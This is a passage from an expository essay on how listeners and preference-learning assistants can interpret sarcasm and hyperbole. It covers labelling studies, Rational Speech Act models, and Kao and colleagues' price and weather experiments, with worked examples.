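These errors may not show in the totals. In the conversations with Steve, outside readers labelled 34% of the replies as sarcastic, close to the writers' 31%, but they did not always choose the same replies. Jang and Frassinelli (2025) looked for what the misjudged replies had in common. Both the writers and the readers had rated each reply from 1 to 6 for sarcasm and for the writer's annoyance.

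In one situation, Steve has spent half a year in Japan and now comments at every meal on how people do things there. The writer replied "That's cool to hear!", meaning it sincerely and without annoyance, and rated both sarcasm and annoyance 1. A reader rated both 6. In another situation, Steve asks about the plan for a date, and the writer replied "We're going for Malaysian and then a gig." The writer rated this as completely sarcastic, but the reader saw no sarcasm, and little in the wording suggests it.

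Across the whole dataset, readers' sarcasm ratings were closer to the writer's own when the writer's annoyance and sarcasm were both high or both low. In those cases, readers who judged the annoyance correctly also tended to judge the sarcasm correctly. When one was high and the other low, as with a sarcastic remark from someone in a good mood, recognising the writer's mood no longer helped. These are correlations, but one simple explanation is that readers guess how the writer feels and infer sarcasm from that.

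Judging whether someone is sarcastic by what most people like works well for speakers with ordinary tastes, but it is a problem for preference learning, where the learner is supposed to find out what a particular person likes. If an owner who enjoys charred toast says "Lovely, nice and black", most readers would assume sarcasm, because most people dislike burnt toast. A learner trained on those readers' labels would then wrongly conclude that the owner dislikes it too.

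Readers' backgrounds also matter. Oprea and Magdy (2020), in *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online*, collected 240 tweets from British women and American men aged 25 to 34 and showed them to readers who shared the writer's background and to others who differed in age, gender, country or native language. Age and whether the reader was a native English speaker both significantly affected how well readers recognised the intended sarcasm. When readers could also see the writer's profile and other tweets, native language mattered less, but age still had a significant effect.

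Readers from different countries also label sarcasm differently when nobody knows what the writer meant. The iSarcasm paper describes a study in which Indian linguists relabelled tweets that Americans had already labelled for sarcasm. Indians and Americans disagreed with each other more than people of the same nationality did, and the Indians disagreed among themselves more than the Americans did. Some cultures, such as the Hua of the New Guinea Highlands, reportedly do not use sarcasm.

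Friends probably understand each other's sarcasm better because they know more about each other's standards. In an example from Oprea and Magdy's 2020 paper, Alice looks into the oven, finds a cake that Bob has forgotten about, and says "Brilliant job!" Bob can understand her only if he shares her view that nobody should serve an overbaked cake. Most people would share that view, but every household also has rules that an outsider would not guess. Friends may also use sarcasm to show affection, so the people who understand it best may hear more of it. Gibbs's 8% describes talk among friends, and the figure might be different for strangers.

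### What readers' labels are worth

Most sarcasm datasets rely on outside readers for their labels, because these readers are easy to recruit and can label old material whose writers are no longer available. But people who label a stranger's conversation with an AI system usually lack the tone of voice, shared history and knowledge of what the speaker normally likes that help a listener in a real conversation.

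A model trained on readers' labels learns to repeat readers' mistakes, and a test based on readers' labels counts those mistakes as correct answers. Jang and Frassinelli cite earlier detectors, trained on readers' labels, whose score fell from 0.75 to 0.33 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when researchers tested them against writers' own labels instead.

Writers' labels are better evidence of what the writers meant, but people may misremember an old tweet, or call it sarcastic because a survey asked them for a sarcastic one. Oprea and Magdy received 1,236 supposedly sarcastic tweets and kept only 777 after quality checks. These checks relied partly on outside judgement, because a linguist assessed whether each writer's explanation made sense.

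The writers' plain rewordings may be the most useful part of iSarcasm for preference learning. One user asked a company whether all its drivers took a course on how to tailgate. From the label "sarcastic", a learner could infer that the question wasn't meant literally, but not what the user wanted. The user's own rewording politely asked the company to tell its drivers to stop tailgating, which states the preference directly.

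## How can a model work out what an exaggeration means?

People rarely restate what they have just said in plain words, so a learner usually has to infer the intended meaning. It can do this with a Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, in which a listener interprets words by reasoning about why a speaker would choose them. Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *(RSA)²*, call RSA the most widespread theory in probabilistic pragmatics, the field that uses probability to model how people understand what others mean.

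The basic RSA model cannot interpret exaggeration. *Nonliteral understanding of number words* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2014) fixes this with two additions, and the extended model predicts quite accurately how people interpret exaggerated prices.

### Three levels of reasoning

At the bottom of an RSA model is the literal listener, $L_0$, who takes words at face value:

$$L_0(m \mid u) \propto [\![u]\!](m)\; P(m)$$

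Here $u$ is the utterance, $m$ is something it might mean, and $P(m)$ is the prior, the probability of $m$ before anyone speaks. The term $[\![u]\!](m)$ is 1 if $u$ is literally true when $m$ is the case, and 0 otherwise. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so to get probabilities we work out the right-hand side for every possible $m$ and divide each result by the total.

Next comes the pragmatic speaker, $S_1$, who has a meaning in mind and chooses words for that listener:

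$$S_1(u \mid m) \propto L_0(m \mid u)^{\alpha}\; e^{-\alpha C(u)}$$

The speaker prefers utterances that are likely to lead the literal listener to $m$. $C(u)$ is the cost of an utterance, such as the effort of saying something long or awkward. $\alpha$ sets how consistently the speaker picks the best option. If $\alpha$ is 1 and costs are equal, the speaker is twice as likely to choose an utterance that is twice as likely to succeed. If $\alpha$ is very large, the speaker nearly always chooses the best option.

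At the top is the pragmatic listener, $L_1$, who hears $u$ and uses Bayes' rule to reason backwards about that speaker:

$$L_1(m \mid u) \propto S_1(u \mid m)\; P(m)$$

A meaning is probable if it was likely to begin with and if a speaker who meant it would probably have said $u$.

Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, illustrate this with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has to pick out one of them with a single word, and says "blue". The literal listener gives each blue object a 50% chance. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only that object. With $\alpha = 1$ and no utterance costs, that speaker says "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third. A speaker who meant the blue square says "blue" half the time, because "blue" and "square" each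 fit two objects. The pragmatic listener compares a half with a third and concludes that the blue square is more likely, by 60% to 40%.

Scontras and colleagues also show that the speaker's formula splits into three factors: whether the utterance is true, how informative it is, and how little effort it takes. These correspond to three of Grice's maxims for cooperative speakers. Unlike Grice's speakers, though, the modeled speaker can't flout the maxim of truthfulness.

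### Why the basic model stays literal

Suppose somebody buys an electric kettle and says that it cost ten thousand dollars. Most people would conclude that it cost much less than that and that the buyer was annoyed about the price. The basic RSA model cannot reach this conclusion, as Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues prove in a few lines. If $u$ is literally false when $m$ is the case, then

$$[\![u]\!](m) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; L_0(m \mid u) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; S_1(u \mid m) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; L_1(m \mid u) = 0$$

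The literal listener assigns $m$ zero probability when it hears $u$. The speaker therefore never uses $u$ to convey $m$, and the pragmatic listener, who knows this, never infers $m$ from $u$. Each level multiplies the probability from the level below, so a probability of zero stays zero at every later level.

Common sense about prices doesn't help. The listener may start out 99% sure that the kettle cost less than $10,000, but every lower price now has a probability of zero, so the listener ends up certain that it cost exactly $10,000. If the listener had thought a $10,000 kettle impossible, every price would have a probability of zero and the formula would give no answer.

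So reasoning about the speaker is not enough for a learner to understand exaggeration. The basic model can only narrow down a literal meaning, as it does with "blue". Given "I'd kill for a coffee", it would make the same mistake as a literal learner.

### Adding feelings and goals

The first change that Kao and colleagues made was to give the meaning two parts. One is the state of the world, $s$, which here is the price. The other is the speaker's affect, $a$, which is 1 if the speaker feels that the item was too expensive and 0 if not. A statement about a price says nothing literally about feelings, but the literal listener knows how people tend to feel about prices:

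$$L_0(s, a \mid u) = \begin{cases} P_A(a \mid s) & \text{if } s = u \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$P_A(a \mid s)$ is the probability that someone who paid $s$ has the feeling $a$. This listener believes the stated price and guesses the buyer's feeling from it. If the listener hears that a kettle cost $10,000, they will guess that the buyer was annoyed.

The second change was to let speakers have different communicative goals. A speaker may want to convey the price, the feeling about it, or both. The goal $g$ works as a filter that keeps only the relevant part of the meaning, so $g(s,a) = s$ for a speaker who cares about the price and $g(s,a) = a$ for one who cares about the feeling. The speaker's rule becomes

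$$S_1(u \mid s, a, g) \propto L_0\big(g(s,a) \mid u\big)\; e^{-C(u)}$$

The first factor is the probability that the literal listener gets the relevant part of the meaning right, whatever they believe about the rest. For a speaker who cares only about the feeling, it is the total probability that the listener gives to the true feeling, added up over all the prices. ($\alpha$ has disappeared because Kao and colleagues in effect set it to 1.)

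The pragmatic listener doesn't know the speaker's goal and has to consider all of them:

$$L_1(s, a \mid u) \propto \sum_g P_S(s)\; P_A(a \mid s)\; P_G(g)\; S_1(u \mid s, a, g)$$

$P_S(s)$ is the prior probability of each price and $P_G(g)$ that of each goal.

The model needs both changes. Without a choice of goals, the speaker would always want the listener to get the price right, and so would never state a false one. Without affect, the speaker could only be talking about the price, and the listener learns nothing useful about the price from a figure that is wrong by thousands of dollars. Exaggeration makes sense only if the speaker wants to convey something other than the number and is willing to let a literal listener get the number wrong.

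### Working through a $10,000 kettle

In an example with made-up numbers, a kettle costs $50, $500 or $10,000, and the buyer can state any of these prices.

| Price | Prior probability | Probability that the buyer is annoyed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.80 | 0.1 |
| $500 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| $10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |

The buyer wants to convey either the price or the feeling, and the two goals are equally likely. All the utterances take the same effort to say. Before the buyer speaks, the chance that they are annoyed is $0.80 \times 0.1 + 0.19 \times 0.5 + 0.01 \times 1$, or 18.5%.

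The literal listener takes whatever price the buyer states as true. It puts the chance that the buyer is annoyed at 10% for "fifty dollars", 50% for "five hundred dollars" and 100% for "ten thousand dollars".

A buyer who wants to convey the price states it truthfully. An annoyed buyer who wants to convey annoyance chooses among the three statements with probabilities proportional to 0.1, 0.5 and 1. These add up to 1.6, so the buyer says "ten thousand dollars" with probability 1/1.6, or 0.625, whatever the kettle really cost. A buyer who is not annoyed and wants to convey that will never say "ten thousand dollars", because it would certainly make the buyer seem annoyed.

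The pragmatic listener now hears "It cost ten thousand dollars" and considers who might have said so. Since everyone who really paid $10,000 is annoyed, only annoyed buyers are left:

| Actual price | Annoyed and paid this | Would say "ten thousand" | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.080 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.625 = 0.3125 | 0.0250 | 0.40 |
| $500 | 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.095 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.625 = 0.3125 | 0.0297 | 0.47 |
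| $10,000 | 0.01 × 1 = 0.010 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.625 = 0.8125 | 0.0081 | 0.13 |

The listener concludes that the buyer is certainly annoyed and that the kettle probably cost $50 or $500. Although $50 is by far the most common price, $500 is slightly more likely here because more of the annoyed buyers paid it. The same calculation gives a 92% chance that the buyer was talking about the annoyance.

A simpler fix would be to assume that people sometimes say the wrong number by accident. Suppose a buyer states each wrong price 5% of the time. The listener would then give the three prices probabilities of about 0.68, 0.16 and 0.15, which is also sensible. But this listener would put the chance of annoyance at only about 30%, because an accidental mistake is no evidence of how the buyer feels. The model of Kao and colleagues infers the reason for the remark as well as correcting the price.

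The three probabilities would be almost the same, at about 0.38, 0.45 and 0.17, even if the buyer could also complain plainly by saying "It was too expensive". Exaggerating and complaining plainly would then be equally good ways to convey the annoyance, so the model explains how a listener can understand an exaggeration but not why a speaker would prefer one.

The assumption about goals matters more. If only 10% of buyers wanted to convey their feelings, the probabilities would be 0.24, 0.29 and 0.47, and the literal price would become the most likely. The listener would still be sure that the buyer was annoyed, but only because anyone who paid $10,000 for a kettle would be annoyed. Kao and colleagues measured how people feel about prices, but they only assumed that every goal was equally likely.

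The model can also interpret a literal price as an exaggeration. If the buyer in this example says "five hundred dollars", the listener gives $50 a probability of 0.52 and $500 a probability of 0.47. This happens because speakers with $\alpha = 1$ often choose poor ways to convey what they mean, so some buyers who paid $50 and want to convey that they are not annoyed still say "five hundred". With $\alpha = 4$, the probability of $500 rises to 0.75, and the reading of "ten thousand dollars" hardly changes. A learner that used such a model would need a carefully chosen $\alpha$ to avoid misinterpreting prices that people meant literally.

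### How closely the model matches people

Kao and colleagues tested their model on electric kettles, watches and laptops, chosen because their typical prices differ. The stated prices ranged from about $50 to about $10,000 and came in pairs of a round number and a "sharp" neighbour, such as $1,000 and $1,001. All participants were in the United States and took part through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

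Two groups of 30 people supplied the background knowledge. One group rated how likely someone was to buy each item at each price. The other rated how likely a buyer was to think the item was expensive, given what it had cost. Neither group saw anything a buyer had said, so their ratings measured knowledge about prices and feelings, not language.

*Inferring the Question-Under-Discussion*, a chapter of an online textbook on these models, lists the results for kettles. About 81% of the probability fell on $50 and $51, and about 2% on $10,000 and $10,001. The chance that the buyer would find the kettle too expensive was 32% at $50, 79% at $500 and 99% at $10,000. If these figures replace the illustrative ones and each pair of neighbouring prices is merged, the two-goal calculation for "ten thousand dollars" gives a 53% chance that the kettle cost about $50 and a 19% chance that it really cost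 $10,000. It also raises the chance that the buyer is annoyed from 42% to 94%.

In the full model, speakers could want to convey the price, the feeling or both, and could care about the exact price or only a rounded one. Sharp numbers also took more effort to say than round ones. These details let the model explain a second habit, called pragmatic halo. If a friend says it took 30 minutes to get a table at a restaurant, most people take this to mean about 30 minutes, but if the friend says 32, they take it to mean exactly 32.

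In the first main experiment, 120 participants each read 15 short scenes in which a friend asks a buyer whether an item was expensive and the buyer answers "It cost $u$ dollars." Participants rated how likely the buyer was to think the item expensive, and then how likely each of ten prices was to be the real one. The less plausible the stated price was for the item, the more participants treated it as an exaggeration. Across all combinations of stated and possible prices, the model's probabilities and participants' ratings had a correlation of 0.968, where 1 would be a perfect match.

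This is a very close fit, though Kao and colleagues adjusted the model's predictions first. They flattened the predicted probabilities because people tend to avoid the ends of a rating scale. Franke (2018), in *Non-literal interpretation of number words*, writes the adjustment as raising each probability to a power, in this case 0.25. It would turn the 0.40, 0.47 and 0.13 of the kettle example into 0.36, 0.37 and 0.27. Kao and colleagues chose the power and the extra cost of sharp numbers to fit the same ratings they were trying to predict. This can't explain much of the match, because they fitted only these two values and the fit was nearly as good over a wide range of costs. But the correlation is stronger evidence that the model gets the pattern right than that its raw probabilities are accurate. When Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues scored the model again, its probabilities differed from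 people's by 0.044 on average, while the average probability is only 0.1 because there are ten possible prices.

The second main experiment tested whether exaggeration conveys feeling. The 160 participants read an item's real price and the price the buyer said it cost, then rated how likely the buyer was to think it too expensive. For the same real price, they inferred more annoyance from an exaggerated statement than from an accurate one, so a buyer who paid $500 for a kettle would seem more annoyed if they said it cost $10,000 than if they said $500.

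The model's predictions of these ratings had a correlation of 0.775 with people's average ratings. That is lower than for prices, but the ratings were noisy. When the researchers split the participants into two halves, the averages of the two halves had a correlation of only 0.833 (the split-half reliability). Averages over all the participants are more reliable, but by the standard correction for this, even a perfect model could have reached only about 0.95. On that basis, the model accounts for roughly two thirds of the variation that is not noise.

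Kao and colleagues also removed parts of the model to see which ones it needed:

| What they removed | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Every goal except conveying the exact price | The model took "1,000 dollars" entirely literally |
| The goals that involve feelings | It took "1,000 dollars" to mean $1,000 or $1,001 |
| Knowledge of which prices are likely | It no longer matched when people heard an exaggeration, or how this differed between items |
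| Knowledge of how people feel about prices | Exaggerated statements no longer conveyed more annoyance than accurate ones |
| The extra cost of sharp numbers | It no longer treated round numbers as less exact |

The first two rows confirm what the formulas imply. The model in the first row included information about how people feel about prices, but could not use it because it assumed that speakers only want to convey the price.

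The middle rows matter more for building a learner. The rules for reasoning about speakers are the same for every item, but they give the wrong answers without measured data on prices and feelings. For example, "It cost 1,000 dollars" is probably an exaggeration about a kettle and probably not about a laptop, but a learner can't tell this from the words alone.

### What a preference learner gains

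Suppose a household assistant does the shopping, and its owner remarks that the last kettle cost $10,000. If the assistant took this literally, it might conclude that the owner values kettles enough to pay that much, and it would then accept a price of $500 for another. With the model of Kao and colleagues, it would conclude that the kettle cost far less but that the owner still found it too expensive, so it would look for a cheaper one next time.

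The model is most useful to preference learning because it recovers the direction of the feeling from a literally false statement and keeps the false number out of the learner's estimates. The learner's estimate of how much the owner cares about saving money no longer depends on whether they said "ten thousand dollars" or "a million".

The model does not recover how strong the feeling is. Affect has only two values, so a mildly irritated buyer and a furious one both count as 1. The certainty of annoyance in the kettle example therefore does not mean that the buyer is very annoyed. A similar model of "I'd kill for a coffee" could establish that the owner wants coffee, and so that coffee's weight is above zero. But it could not give the size of that weight, which an assistant needs to choose between making coffee and minding the stew.

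Kao and colleagues used two values for affect purely for simplicity, and their formulas allow a finer scale. *Understanding Hyperbole using RSA*, a Pyro programming tutorial that rebuilds the model, calls its treatment of affect very simple. It points to later work that gives affect two dimensions, valence (positive or negative) and arousal (strong or weak), which also lets the model handle irony. But each extra level of feeling needs its own measurements, such as how often people who pay $500 for a kettle are mildly irritated and how often they are furious.

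The direction of the feeling is also partly built into the model. It considers only the feeling that an item was too expensive, so it never has to distinguish delight from dismay. The researchers chose this feeling because earlier studies suggested that people exaggerate to express negative attitudes more often than positive ones. But "This kettle must have cost ten thousand dollars!" could be praise for a beautiful kettle, and a learner that considered only annoyance could not interpret it that way.

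Prices are also an unusually easy subject because they have a natural scale, their literal meanings are exact, and people roughly agree about what things cost. For "I'd kill for a coffee", it is much less obvious which possible states to list, or what else the speaker might have said. A household assistant would need such lists, with probabilities, for food, noise, cleaning and everything else its owner talks about. Language models may be an easy source of the probabilities. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues, 2025) found that three language models gave estimates close to people's for the same three items.

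Even good estimates of this kind describe people in general. *Quantifying Hyperbole* (Harman and Strine, 2023) asked people to estimate real quantities from literal and exaggerated descriptions, such as catching "a fish" or "a fish the size of a whale". The estimates depended on the wording, the context and who was speaking. The model of Kao and colleagues does not account for who is speaking, so it uses the same $P_A$ for a student on a tight budget as for a millionaire who collects kettles. This is awkward for a preference learner, because how a particular owner feels about spending $500 on a kettle is the kind of fact it is trying to learn.

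## How can a model work out that a speaker means the opposite?

The model of Kao and colleagues can interpret "It cost ten thousand dollars" because the false price still indicates the buyer's true feeling. Sarcastic praise, taken literally, indicates the opposite of what the speaker feels. If an assistant burns the dinner and its owner says "Great job", a literal listener infers that the owner is pleased. The speakers in these models choose words for their effect on a literal listener, so they seem to have no reason ever to use sarcastic praise.

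Anyone who wants to model irony therefore has to explain why people would say the opposite of what they mean. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several explanations. In *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather*, Kao and Goodman (2015) proposed one that requires only a small change to an RSA model.

### Three accounts of irony

Grice's account, in which the speaker says something openly false and the hearer looks for the intended claim, covers remarks such as "X is a fine friend". In the survey *Irony*, Giora (1998) reports two objections by Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson. They object that Grice does not explain why a speaker would say this instead of "X is a bad friend", and that some ironic remarks are true. For example, two people in a shop see a customer who is blind with rage, and one says to the other, "You can tell he is upset." He is upset, so there is no falsehood for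 the hearer to notice or reverse.

Sperber and Wilson proposed instead that an ironic speaker echoes a thought and shows that they reject it. The thought may be something another person said, or something people commonly believe or hope. In their example, a man says that it's a lovely day for a picnic. If the sun shines, his companion might say happily, "It's a lovely day for a picnic, indeed." If it rains, she might say the same words with scorn. She repeats his thought both times, and only her attitude to it differs. On this account, "lovely" keeps its usual meaning even in the scornful reply. She repeats his prediction to show him how badly it turned out, which a plain complaint about the rain would not do.

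Clark and Gerrig (1984), in *On the pretense theory of irony*, argued that an ironic speaker pretends to be an injudicious person talking to an uninitiated audience, and expects the real audience to see through the pretence. Giora (1995), in *On Irony & Negation*, illustrates this with someone who says "What a lovely party!" at a lousy one. The speaker pretends to be a guest with no judgement talking to people gullible enough to agree, and the real listener is supposed to enjoy recognising the ridicule.

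The main difference between the two theories is that an echo needs a source. Clark and Gerrig pointed to *A Modest Proposal*, Jonathan Swift's 1729 satire recommending that poor Irish families sell their children as food. Readers can easily see Swift as playing a man who held this opinion, even though anyone he might have been echoing is hard to identify. Still, experiments suggest that echoes help people recognise irony. In *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony*, Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984) gave readers short stories that ended with an ironic remark. Readers were more likely to notice the irony if the remark echoed something earlier in the story. Gibbs (1986), in *On the Psycholinguistics of Sarcasm*, found that people also understood sarcasm faster when the echo was explicit.

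None of these theories comes with probabilities, which a preference learner needs if it is to weigh an ironic reading against a literal one.

### Adding the strength of a feeling

Kao and Goodman applied the structure of the price model to the weather, which can be terrible, bad, neutral, good or amazing. They first gave the speaker's affect only one dimension, valence, so the speaker feels either positive or negative about the weather. In a simulation, this model could interpret exaggeration. When the weather looked bad and the speaker called it terrible, the listener concluded that it was just bad. But when the weather looked amazing and the speaker called it terrible, the listener concluded that it really was terrible. A pleased speaker had nothing true to convey with a negative word, so the listener ruled out that the speaker was pleased.

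They then added a second dimension, arousal, which is how strong the feeling is. Anger is negative with high arousal, and contentment is positive with low arousal. For someone who is delighted with the weather, "terrible" has the wrong valence but the right arousal. A speaker whose goal is to show strong feeling can therefore use it, as long as the listener can tell from the sky that the feeling is positive.

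The calculation is easy to follow with numbers. A formalisation of the model in the proof checker Lean, which shares the paper's title, *Let's Talk (Ironically) About the Weather*, supplies rough values for a beautiful day:

| Weather | Chance on this day | Speaker would be pleased | Speaker would feel strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrible | 0.1% | 1% | 90% |
| Bad | 0.6% | 15% | 40% |
| Neutral | 5.8% | 50% | 10% |
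| Good | 35.0% | 85% | 40% |
| Amazing | 58.4% | 99% | 90% |

The speaker wants to convey the weather 30% of the time, the valence of their feeling 30% of the time, and its arousal 40% of the time. Suppose the weather is amazing and the speaker is delighted. If they want to convey the weather, they say "amazing". If they want to convey that they are pleased, they say "terrible" only 0.4% of the time, because it makes a literal listener think they are displeased. If they want to convey that they feel strongly, they choose each of the five words in proportion to its figure in the last column. Those figures add up to 270%, so they say "terrible" a third of the time and "amazing" equally often. Overall, this speaker calls the weather terrible about 13% of the time.

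A displeased speaker is more likely to say "terrible", but few people are displeased on such a day. The pragmatic listener combines these facts to infer a 67% probability of amazing weather and 27% of good weather, and that the speaker is probably pleased.

The next table shows how the conclusion depends on the arousal goal and on what the listener can see. In the version without the arousal goal, the speaker is equally likely to want to convey the weather or the valence. In the row with no view, all five kinds of weather are equally likely.

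| What the listener sees | Chance that the speaker is pleased, before they speak | After "terrible", without the arousal goal | After "terrible", with the arousal goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beautiful day | 91% | 9% | 84% |
| No view | 50% | 1% | 21% |
| A storm | 9% | 1% | 2% |

Without the arousal goal, the listener on a beautiful day misjudges the speaker's feeling. With these values, it infers that the weather is probably good and that the speaker dislikes it, whereas in Kao and Goodman's simulation it inferred that the weather was terrible.

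Even in the full model, hearing "terrible" slightly lowers the listener's confidence that the speaker is pleased, from 91% to 84%. The remark mainly changes the listener's belief about arousal, raising the chance of strong feeling from 68% to 88%. In this example, the listener already has a good idea of the speaker's valence from the sky rather than from the ironic remark, and the arousal goal stops "terrible" from overturning it. Without a view of the sky, the listener takes the same word literally.

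### Nine views from a window

To test the model, Kao and Goodman needed to know what people believe about the weather before anyone speaks. They chose nine photographs, three of sunny weather, three of cloudy weather and three of rain or snow. In the first experiment, 49 people imagined someone looking out at each view. They judged how that person would rate the weather, from terrible to amazing, and how likely the person was to feel each of seven emotions: excited, happy, content, neutral, sad, disgusted and angry.

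Kao and Goodman derived the two dimensions of affect from these emotion ratings using principal component analysis, which finds the few underlying scales along which ratings vary most. The first scale corresponded to valence and accounted for 69% of the variation, and the second corresponded to arousal and accounted for 14%. They converted positions on each scale into probabilities.

In the second experiment, 59 other people saw the same pictures, but now the person at the window told a friend "The weather is ___!" with a randomly chosen adjective (terrible, bad, ok, good or amazing). Participants rated how ironic the remark was, how the speaker would really rate the weather, and how likely the speaker was to feel each emotion.

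Participants recognised irony from the mismatch between word and picture. They gave "terrible" an average irony rating of 0.90 out of 1 for one of the sunny pictures, but only 0.15 for one of the pictures of bad weather. They also interpreted the remarks much as the model does, judging that the speaker most likely found the weather amazing in the sunny case and merely bad in the other.

With nine pictures and five adjectives there were 45 combinations. Kao and Goodman compared several models with people's judgements across all of them:

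| Model | Weather | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the words literally | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Ignores the words and uses only the picture | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Has valence but no arousal | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Has valence and arousal | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Best possible, given the noise in people's ratings | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

The figures are correlations, and the full model does best on all three measures. For valence, it matches people about as closely as the noise in their ratings allows. Valence matters most to a preference learner because a mistake about it reverses the preference. People also rated a remark as more ironic the further the model's inferred valence was from the word's literal valence, with a correlation of 0.86.

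The model without arousal does worse on valence than the model that doesn't use the words at all, because it still interprets too much of the sarcasm literally.

### How much comes from the scene

A model given only the picture, without the remark, reaches a correlation of 0.84 with people's judgements of valence. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation it accounts for, so the picture alone accounts for about 71% of the variation in those judgements, and the full model for about 92%. For the weather itself, the shares are 62% and 74%. The words and the reasoning about the speaker clearly help, but most of the success comes from information about what the weather looks like and how people feel about such weather.

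This is partly a result of the design, since nearly everyone prefers sunshine to sleet and both the speaker and the listener could see the sky. But the model also uses the speaker's choice of words, not just the picture. In Kao and Goodman's simulation of an amazing day, "The weather is ok" led the listener to conclude that the weather was neutral. "Ok" suggests low arousal, so a speaker with strong feelings would have had little reason to choose it.

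The goal probabilities deserve more caution. Kao and Goodman chose them, along with a number for how consistently the speaker picks the best word, to match the second experiment as closely as possible, and then reported the match to that same experiment. Three adjustable numbers could hardly produce such a good fit across 45 combinations by themselves, and the chosen goal probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 are close to equal. But the interpretation can be sensitive to the goal probabilities. If the probability of the arousal goal in the worked example were 0.1, with the other two goals equally likely, the chance that the speaker is pleased would fall from 84% to 57%. A household assistant would need goal probabilities for remarks about dinner, and nobody has shown that the ones for weather would work for them.

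A high correlation can also hide sizeable errors. When Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues rebuilt the model and ran it on the same data, its probabilities for the five kinds of weather differed from people's by 0.128 on average. That is about half the literal listener's error of 0.238, but it is large relative to the average probability of 0.2. The price model's error is smaller relative to its own average probability.

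The experiment may also have made people more inclined to hear irony than usual. Because the adjectives were random, 12 of the 45 combinations, over a quarter, paired a negative word with sunshine or a positive one with rain or snow. In Gibbs's recordings of friends, only 8% of turns were ironic. Participants also had to rate each remark for irony before they interpreted it. Cao, Zhou and Zhang (2024), in *Uncovering echoic mechanisms in verbal irony comprehension*, cite earlier evidence that readers learn to anticipate irony when an experiment uses it predictably, and they added 240 ordinary stories to their own experiment to prevent this.

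### Why praise is the easier thing to say ironically

The arousal goal explains how a listener can understand irony, but it explains less well why a speaker would use it. In the worked example, a delighted speaker who wants to show strong feeling is equally likely to say "terrible" and "amazing", because both words are equally forceful. Real speakers seem to choose the ironic word for a reason, such as mocking somebody's forecast.

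Kao and Goodman acknowledge this gap. They note that people often use irony to remind a listener of an earlier remark that turned out to be false, or of a positive norm that someone has violated. They also note that their model captures neither this use of irony nor the idea of pretence.

The formulas therefore treat positive and negative words alike. The values in the worked example are symmetrical, so a listener who hears "amazing" in a storm would be 84% sure that the speaker is displeased, just as one who hears "terrible" on a beautiful day would be 84% sure that the speaker is pleased. Any difference between positive and negative words has to come from the measured beliefs about weather and feelings.

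Kreuz and Glucksberg (1989) point out in *How to Be Sarcastic* that people can easily say "A fine friend you are" sarcastically, but "You're a terrible friend" works as irony only in special circumstances. Their explanation builds on the echo theory. Social norms and expectations are almost always positive, for example that friends should be loyal, dinners edible and picnics dry. A speaker can allude to such a norm with ironic praise even if nobody has mentioned it. Ironic blame needs an explicit source, such as an earlier worry, because there is no general expectation of failure to allude to. In three experiments, they compared stories with and without an explicit victim, a person at whom the sarcasm was aimed. The results supported their theory that a victim can make ironic blame understandable by supplying the missing source.

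Later evidence is more mixed. Cao and colleagues wrote stories in Mandarin, such as one in which two coworkers visit a café and one comments on the noise. In some versions the comment echoed an earlier hope or worry, and in others the earlier remark had suggested the opposite. Thirty students rated how ironic the comments were. They rated calling a noisy café quiet about equally ironic either way. They rated calling a quiet café noisy as more ironic when somebody had worried about noise beforehand, with an average rating of 5.16 against 4.85. This is the pattern Kreuz and Glucksberg would expect, though the difference is small.

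Reading times from a separate group of 35 people fit the theory less well. An echo helped readers understand ironic praise faster but slowed them down on ironic blame, where it should have helped most. Cao and colleagues also cite a 2002 study by Kreuz and Link in which expectations did not affect how people interpreted either kind of irony.

The weather experiment shows that listeners can recognise ironic blame without an explicit source. Nobody in it had forecast rain, yet participants looking at a sunny view were nearly certain that "The weather is terrible" was ironic. When the facts are visible and tastes hardly vary, a sincere reading may be so implausible that listeners don't need an earlier statement for the remark to echo. Remarks to a household assistant are rarely that clear. If the owner criticises a dinner that looks fine, the most likely explanation is that the owner didn't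 enjoy it.

A preference learner should therefore at first assume that praise of a bad result is more likely to be ironic than criticism of a good one. It should also keep a record of the conversation. Cao and colleagues discuss "you sure are a crummy helper!" as an example of ironic blame when the helper has already admitted to being bad in the kitchen. An assistant that had warned "I may not be very good at this" and then cooked an excellent meal could easily hear something similar, and its warning would be the best clue that the owner was pleased.

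### Attempts to model echo and pretence

*Verbal Irony, Pretense, and the Common Ground* (Bergen, 2019) describes a way to add pretence to an RSA model. The speaker pretends that the world is different, or pretends to see it differently, to inform the listener about their common ground (what they both know that they both know). Bergen calls this countersignalling, which means showing that one has something by not bothering to prove it, as when a famous professor leaves the title off a business card. When an owner says "Great job" over a burnt dinner, the pretence works only if both people already know that the dinner is ruined and that ruined dinners are bad. By risking the remark, the owner shows confidence that they share this knowledge.

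This gives the speaker a better reason to use irony than a random choice between two strong words, and it fits the observation that friends use irony to bond. But it is less encouraging for preference learning, because if a sarcastic remark mainly conveys what the speaker believes both sides already know, it is least informative to a listener who doesn't know it yet.

*A Unified Theory of Language* (2025) gives a simple formal version of the echo theory. In this version, an ironic tone adds two facts to the meaning of a statement $Y$: some people $P$ believe $Y$, and the speaker does not. The listener has to work out who $P$ is from the conversation. In "Yeah, sure!", it is usually the previous speaker. This version has no probabilities, so a learner cannot use it alone to estimate how likely an ironic reading is when no ironic tone can be heard.

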